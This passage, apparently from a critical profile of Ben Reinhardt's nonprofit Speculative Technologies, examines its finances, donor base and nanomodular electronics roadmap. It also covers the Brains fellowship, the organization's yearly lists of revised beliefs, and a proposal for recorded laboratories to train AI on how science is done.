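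The only outside grants were $175,000 to Georgia Tech's foundation for early electronics experiments. Reinhardt had estimated the cost of a set of DARPA seedlings at $1 million or more. Over the same three years, the organization charged about $611,000 in outside contractors' fees to its programs, including $115,500 in 2023 for Quentin Dudley, a program lead. This spending fits PARPA's first stage, the search for good programs, but it could not have tested whether full programs produce unusual technology.

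Reinhardt's pay rose from $45,000 in 2022 to $120,000 in 2023 and $124,800 in 2024. The chief operating officer, Jessica Alfoldi, earned $200,000 in 2024. The organization reported having no conflict-of-interest policy in its first two returns but had adopted one by the third. No independent auditor examined the accounts in any of the three years, which is common for a nonprofit of this size but means the figures are self-reported.

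### Why technology founders rarely donate

Reinhardt told OSV that people who got rich from technology are mostly not the natural donors they appear to be. In what he admitted was a caricature, he said they believe that if something is valuable, a good founder can build a company that captures enough of the value to reward investors. If nobody can, they think, either the thing isn't valuable or the founder isn't good enough. Many also regard nonprofits as wasteful, and Reinhardt thinks they are often right. Most made their fortunes from software that depended on other people's research, so they have little feel for how research works or what to expect from it. He told Lux Capital that a busy donor can't judge a research proposal as easily as whether a soup kitchen hands out soup.

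The launch backers complicate this account. Three of the four, Schmidt Futures, Collison and Protocol Labs, had money from technology, and only Sloan's came from an older industrial fortune. The claim about what most founders do could still hold, since a handful of donors can be rare exceptions. Two of them even fit his explanation, because Eric Schmidt had worked at Xerox's Palo Alto research center and Collison was already interested in how progress happens. But technology money was the organization's main visible source of support, and the difficulty was getting beyond a small circle of people who already cared about the subject.

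Contributions fell by nearly half in the year of the public launch and had not returned to their 2022 level by 2024. Reinhardt's explanation is that donors misunderstand research. A simpler explanation is that they were waiting for results. He told OSV that most of his projects were stuck at a stage before they could show results, because they lacked time and money. If donors wait for evidence and the lab needs donations to produce it, both can stay stuck for a long time even if everyone understands research.

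His remedies are mostly about status. He wants founders to "pay it forward", because the researchers whose work made them rich may be dead and can't be repaid. He would also name technologies, and even units of measurement, after funders, since such names outlast those on university buildings.

### What government can and cannot fund

Reinhardt thinks the common assumption that governments should pay for research that markets neglect is itself harmful, because it leads other funders to leave that research to the state. The state then works under the constraints he had met at NASA, politics and having to justify work in advance. He thinks politics adds extra goals to each research grant.

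His best example is the research grant that also serves as a training grant. It may pay only for graduate students, because Congress also wants a skilled workforce. Reinhardt compares this to having interns build a company's new product. A professor who could get more done by buying machines to automate the lab has little reason to try, and the grant's rules often forbid it.

These are real constraints, but they are rules that a government could change, and Reinhardt has spent some effort trying to change them. His page at the Institute for Progress lists the 2022 paper proposing public money for independent research organizations, and an August 2025 report on "block-grant labs" that could generate real-world data for AI. Both suggest that he thinks government money can be useful. His objection seems to be about timing, because he thinks governments are bad at backing something strange before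 it has a record.

For the later stage, Reinhardt again compares research organizations to libraries. Andrew Carnegie paid for a town's library building on condition that the town paid to run it, so he took the early risk without having to support the library forever. Reinhardt would like governments to take over research organizations on similar terms, once they have a track record. The comparison makes this handover look a little easier than it is, because a town knew what a library was for before it agreed, and Carnegie had the town's promise before he built. Speculative Technologies reported no government grants in 2024 and was still building its track record.

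## Programs, changes of mind and present role

Speculative Technologies has four research programs, but it has had the resources to develop only one, nanomodular electronics, very far. In December 2024, Reinhardt told OSV that it was the most promising of his projects, "just because" it was the one that had received some time and money.

### Nanomodular electronics

Michael Filler of Georgia Tech leads the program. By December 2025 he was also deputy director of the university's Institute for Matter and Systems (Georgia Tech, 2025). The program aims to replace the chip factory with something closer to a desktop printer.

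A conventional factory builds a chip's transistors and wires together, layer by layer, on a single silicon wafer, in a process that can take 1,400 steps. Nobody can remove or replace a part afterwards, so one bad component can ruin the whole circuit. Everything therefore has to be extremely clean, and each step has to be compatible with all the others. In *Nanomodular Electronics*, the program's roadmap, Filler and Reinhardt (2023) trace many of the industry's troubles, including the cost of factories, to this process. They estimate that a new factory costs about $100 million for chips of late-1990s quality and about $10 billion for advanced ones.

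In their alternative, a supplier makes transistors, sensors and other components separately and suspends them in a liquid "ink". The user's machine deposits the ink on a surface, where the components land only roughly in the right places. A camera then finds the position and angle of each one, software plans wires to fit that layout, and the machine prints them. If a component is defective or badly placed, the software can leave it unconnected.

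This would keep the dangerous work away from the user. Making good transistors takes temperatures of 400–700 °C and chemicals such as hydrofluoric acid, but a machine can print wires below 200 °C. That lower temperature would allow circuits on plastic or paper. One circuit could also mix materials that a silicon factory can't easily combine.

The roadmap estimates that transistors cost about $10 billion per kilogram, thousands to millions of times as much as drugs. Price per kilogram is a poor guide to the possible savings because nobody buys transistors by weight. If engineers shrink a transistor to a quarter of its mass and halve its price, buyers save money even though the price per kilogram doubles.

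Filler and Reinhardt have a modest performance target. They want circuits of around 10,000 components, roughly three to four times as many transistors as in two famous processors of the 1970s, with transistors as good as those of the late 1990s. The machine should wire such a circuit in under ten minutes. They assume five connections per component, a spacing of 10 micrometers and a printing speed of one millimeter per second, so the circuit would need half a meter of wire and take a little over eight minutes to print. That estimate holds only if every wire runs to a neighboring component. If the average wire were ten times as long, printing would take nearly an hour and a half at that speed, although some laboratory printers are already much faster.

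Filler has since worked on this problem with three computer scientists. Because every circuit lands differently, the software has to plan each one before the machine can wire it. In *Algorithmic Tradeoff Exploration for Component Placement and Wire Routing in Nanomodular Electronics*, Song, Daglis and colleagues (2025) adapted standard chip-design methods to study the trade-off between calculation time and printing time. A longer calculation can find shorter wires, which print faster, so the plan with the least wire may not be the fastest overall. The paper follows up on the roadmap, but Filler's involvement doesn't show that Speculative Technologies paid for it.

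### What laboratories have demonstrated

By 2023, researchers had demonstrated parts of every step, but only separately. Two Georgia Tech labs, one of them Filler's, had grown a "proto-transistor" on a silicon nanowire. It lacked only the metal gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. On flat wafers, the same method had produced the complete layered structure around the gate, which performed much like a conventional one, but researchers had not yet combined the two results.

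Another group had used an ink of carbon nanotubes to make the logic gates of a 16-bit microprocessor. Filler and Reinhardt point out that a conventional factory made the rest of that chip, and that nanotubes are much simpler than the transistors they need to suspend. For placement, they cite a technique that assembled thousands of nanowires with a yield above 98.5%. At 98.5%, a circuit of 10,000 components would still have 150 failures, so the software has to work around them.

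Filler and Reinhardt describe growing nanowires on the inner surfaces of tiny hollow capsules. Their boldest claim is an estimate that a one-cubic-meter reactor could make about as many transistors in a day as the world's chip industry makes in a year. They extrapolated this from growth rates and surface area, and the nanowires were not yet finished transistors.

The program was to begin with about a year of experiments on the biggest risks. One is that the components clump together in the ink. A coating could prevent this and might also keep out impurities, but it would have to come off before wiring. The ink would pass if more than 90% of the silicon stand-ins stayed separate for 24 hours and could then be wired with little electrical resistance. That is a sensible first test, but 24 hours is far shorter than the months or years that the roadmap suggests people could store components. A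 third experiment was to show in simulation that software could connect 10,000 components that had landed up to two micrometers out of place and 20 degrees askew.

Another four years would go into building the machine for a student competition, which Speculative Technologies also gives as the program's goal. At a workshop in Miami in March 2022, the planners had also considered aiming for a common timer chip or cryptographic circuits. They preferred a competition because students' unpredictable requests would require a flexible machine. Their model is iGEM, a synthetic biology contest that has grown from six teams to more than 3,600. Filler and Reinhardt admit that this is a gamble, since a machine designed to do everything may not be useful for anything. A contest also avoids direct comparison with ordinary chips, which gives the technology time to improve but delays finding out whether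 anyone would pay for it.

Twenty-one months after the roadmap came out, Reinhardt told OSV that the program had done "some" of the early experiments and shown that the idea was not impossible. The program was therefore well behind its one-year schedule. According to the roadmap, the work would take longer with less money, and Speculative Technologies' $175,000 in grants to Georgia Tech would not have bought much research.

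### The other three programs

The remaining programs also try to make things in new ways, in these cases by borrowing from biology. Speculative Technologies describes them on its home page:

- **Molecular additive manufacturing**, led by Chris Wintersinger, would build materials from nanoscale pieces by using a template to fix proteins, polymers and inorganic molecules in a precise pattern. Possible products include catalysts and water filters. It is close to the positional chemistry program that Reinhardt sketched in 2021.
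- **Impossible Fibers**, led by Tim McGee, starts from the fact that natural materials such as spider silk outperform synthetic ones in several ways at once. The aim is to make fibers by the same mechanisms that living things use.
- **Carbon to Chemicals**, led by Quentin Dudley, would take enzymes out of organisms and put them to work in a bioreactor. They would turn sugar, or even carbon dioxide from the air, into chemicals that now come from petroleum. Such cell-free manufacturing already exists, but only on a small scale and for a limited range of products.

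The page lists no papers, spinouts or follow-on funding for any of the three, and it doesn't list any of them as closed. This fits Reinhardt's remark that most of the organization's projects had stalled before they could show results.

### Training research leaders

Brains is a 15-week, part-time accelerator for people who want to lead coordinated research programs, Reinhardt's umbrella term for DARPA programs, focused research organizations and similar efforts. Fellows learn to design a program, manage scientists and pitch to funders, and they finish with a two-page proposal and a presentation.

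O'Shaughnessy Ventures gave Reinhardt a grant in 2023 to launch the first cohort. In the December 2024 interview, the firm's founder, Jim O'Shaughnessy, called himself a "massive supporter". The interview is a good source for what Reinhardt thinks, but he faced few difficult questions.

The best figures on Brains come from the organization's request for a student to evaluate the program, which the Fels Institute of Government at the University of Pennsylvania published. About 100 people apply each year, and each cohort starts with 16. Five people dropped out of the first cohort, which ran from January to April 2024, and one dropped out of the second, which ran from February to May 2025. The share who finished rose from 69% to 94%.

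The organization's "true metric" is how many fellows are leading coordinated research programs two years after the course, rather than how many finish it. The first cohort reached the two-year mark in April 2026 and the second will reach it in May 2027. Even a high number would be hard to interpret, because Brains picks people who already look likely to succeed. Speculative Technologies' *Meet the 2025 Brains Fellows* introduces Blake Courter, who had founded one engineering software company, been an executive at another, and was now building open-source engineering tools. Another fellow, the geneticist Alina Chan, was building an atlas of research that could cause pandemics. If either later leads a large program, Brains may deserve only a little of the credit. The student evaluator was to have the applications of people Brains had turned down. Comparing the fellows with those applicants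 would help, but Brains had already judged the applicants less promising.

People who don't get a place can use the *Research Leader's Playbook*, a textbook on the same skills. Reinhardt told OSV that it covers designing, running and selling a program. Running one includes deciding when to kill a project and when to fire someone. Even without a product, the leader has to persuade an agency director or a donor to fund the program and good people to join it. Reinhardt, who thinks poor salesmanship hurt his own startup, said he wished he had learned much earlier that one person needs all of these skills.

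The organization has also worked with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder partly inspired by DARPA. Together they were preparing a public library of advice on running coordinated programs, and Speculative Technologies was designing one-to-one mentoring for ARIA's programme directors. This work is better evidence of Reinhardt's standing than praise from readers, because it shows that an institution with its own programs to run values his knowledge of the ARPA model. It does not show that his own organization has made the model work.

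### Two yearly reviews

Speculative Technologies calls itself an institutional experiment and publishes a yearly list of the beliefs it has kept, changed or added. The table summarizes its *Spectech Lessons and Updated Hypotheses from 2024* and *Spectech Lessons and Updated Hypotheses from 2025*.

| | Review of 2024 | Review of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | More ideas lack a home than one organization can handle; governments struggle with ambitious research; bureaucracies are very hard for a new organization to work with; materials and manufacturing are a high-impact focus; universities monopolize noncommercial research; using only outside research groups is severely limiting | Governments struggle with ambitious research; materials and manufacturing are a high-impact focus; using only outside research groups is severely limiting; universities need unbundling; the organization must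 learn to use AI well |
| Changed or wrong | Corporate research has been gutted; single programs in materials and manufacturing are harder to fund than expected; nonprofits have many subtle annoyances | Coordinated research programs are now "bottom-of-the-funnel limited" |
| New | Universities need unbundling; funding individual lead scientists holds back progress; the organization must learn to use AI well; systemic problems are widening the gap between research and products; intellectual property often does more harm than good | Much technology work suits neither venture capital nor philanthropy; one new manufacturing paradigm deserves focus; misfit and ambitious researchers need a physical home; progress is easier once work is under way; people rarely want to fund the high-risk part of research; deadlines are very powerful |

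Few nonprofits that depend on donors publish a list of what they got wrong. The lists are less precise than the hypotheses in Reinhardt's 2021 manual, though. For example, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the belief that deadlines are powerful. The reasoning behind the changed and new beliefs in the 2024 review was also initially paywalled to encourage readers to subscribe or donate.

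The conclusion about outside groups matters most because it goes against the externalized research in Reinhardt's 2021 plan. The 2024 review lists that conclusion among the beliefs he had kept from the year before, so he had probably changed his mind within a year of the public launch.

The nanomodular roadmap shows why outside work is difficult. The printed wires have to be narrower than the smallest feature they connect to, and whatever protects a component in the ink must not interfere with the wiring. A discovery in one lab can therefore change what another lab should do, and contracts between separate institutions slow such changes.

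The words "in the 21st century" in the original hypothesis suggest another reason. A research manager in the 1960s could hire large corporate laboratories that employed professional engineers. Reinhardt thinks companies have since cut most of that research, leaving mainly universities and startups. A program that relies on them takes on the constraints it was supposed to escape. The manual had listed this among the ways the approach could be wrong. Still, the organization has little evidence of its own, since by the end of 2024 Georgia Tech's foundation was the only outside institution it had given grants to.

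The plan for a permanent workshop follows from this. The workshop would bring researchers together in one place and let them start before anyone has funded a full program. *Lessons from Ben Reinhardt*, Buteau's summary of his writing, mentions a related proposal for apprentices to learn through serious work inside a research lab. That would also be one way to unbundle the university, which for Reinhardt means giving education, basic discovery and technology development their own institutions.

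A building would reduce the flexibility that made outside work attractive. A well-equipped laboratory would also need much more money than the organization had ever raised in a year, and the organization ended 2024 with less than $1 million in net assets. Focusing on one manufacturing paradigm would lower the cost but concentrate the risk that Reinhardt wanted to spread across seven programs.

The other changes of mind are mostly about money. In sales, the bottom of the funnel is the last stage, where a few of the many interested people buy. The 2025 review therefore seems to mean that the main shortage is now in getting programs funded and running, rather than in good ideas and capable leaders. If so, training more leaders will achieve little until there are more programs for them to lead, which is awkward for Brains. The belief that much of this work suits neither investors nor donors is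 more awkward still for an organization that depends on donations. Fees for services, which made up about 18% of its revenue in 2024, may become more important.

The review also treats 2025 as proof that ambitious research should depend mainly on private money. The US government had suspended or revoked university grants, and research agencies had gone through hiring freezes and staff turnover. Those are good reasons not to rely on government alone, but the organization's own accounts show that donors can be unreliable too.

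### Recording how scientists work

In August 2025, Reinhardt nevertheless proposed a $2 billion public program in *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works*, published by the Institute for Progress. The proposal starts from what scientific papers leave out. A paper on carbon nanotubes might include the instruction to heat a carbon source to 800 °C with a nickel catalyst, but omit that the reactor needs three hours to settle or that residue from the previous run changes the result. Scientists learn such things by watching, listening and fixing failures, but an AI system trained only on papers and tidy datasets can't learn them.

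Reinhardt compares this with language models, which became broadly useful by training on the messy data of the internet. Laboratory work has no equivalent record, so he wants new laboratories that would create one with body cameras and logs of every keystroke and machine instruction. Each would do serious research, record it, and train AI models to help with the next round. He wants each laboratory to do all three because nobody knows beforehand which data will matter, and because recordings of trivial work would produce models useful only for trivial work.

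The money would come mainly as block grants, which a laboratory can spend as it sees fit. Twenty pilot laboratories would receive $10 million each over two years. Expert reviewers would then choose five to continue for three years, and review them again before a final three years. The summary lists these later stages at $50 million a year per laboratory, but a later passage gives $60 million, which is the figure that matches the $2 billion total.

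The design corrects a weakness in Reinhardt's 2022 proposal, under which a board would have graded every organization each year. Reviewers would instead wait two or three years and judge what a laboratory had done, without preset milestones. He also moved away from permanent support for the best organizations. Laboratories would close after eight years by default, partly to make the plan easier for politicians to accept.

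The proposal gives no calculation to support its largest promise, that research could become 10 to 100 times as productive in the chosen fields. Constant recording might also put off some of the best scientists, and the proposal sensibly requires the pilots to demonstrate, among other things, productivity "under heavy monitoring". Access is another difficulty, because Reinhardt wants the data to be a public good but would let companies pay 25–50% of the costs in return for preferential use. For safety, he would exclude the most dangerous research, vet users and set up a separate security organization, though he concedes that no safeguard is perfect.

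The case for public money also depends on a prediction that companies would rarely do this work outside very profitable niches. By the end of the year, Speculative Technologies noted in its own review that Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences and Jeff Bezos' Project Prometheus had raised huge sums for AI in science, and that much of the field's attention was on drugs and materials. Private investors were clearly more interested than the proposal had suggested. The stronger argument for a public program is now that private investors have less reason to share what they record.

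### Present role

The Institute for Progress calls Reinhardt chief executive of Speculative Technologies, and the Foresight Institute calls him Speculative Technologies' founder and director. Besides the yearly reviews, he has published essays for the organization on humanoid robots in manufacturing, what it takes for a technology to scale, and who pays for "misfit" research. The review of 2025, published under his byline, sets out the organization's beliefs going into 2026, when it still needed to build a physical home.
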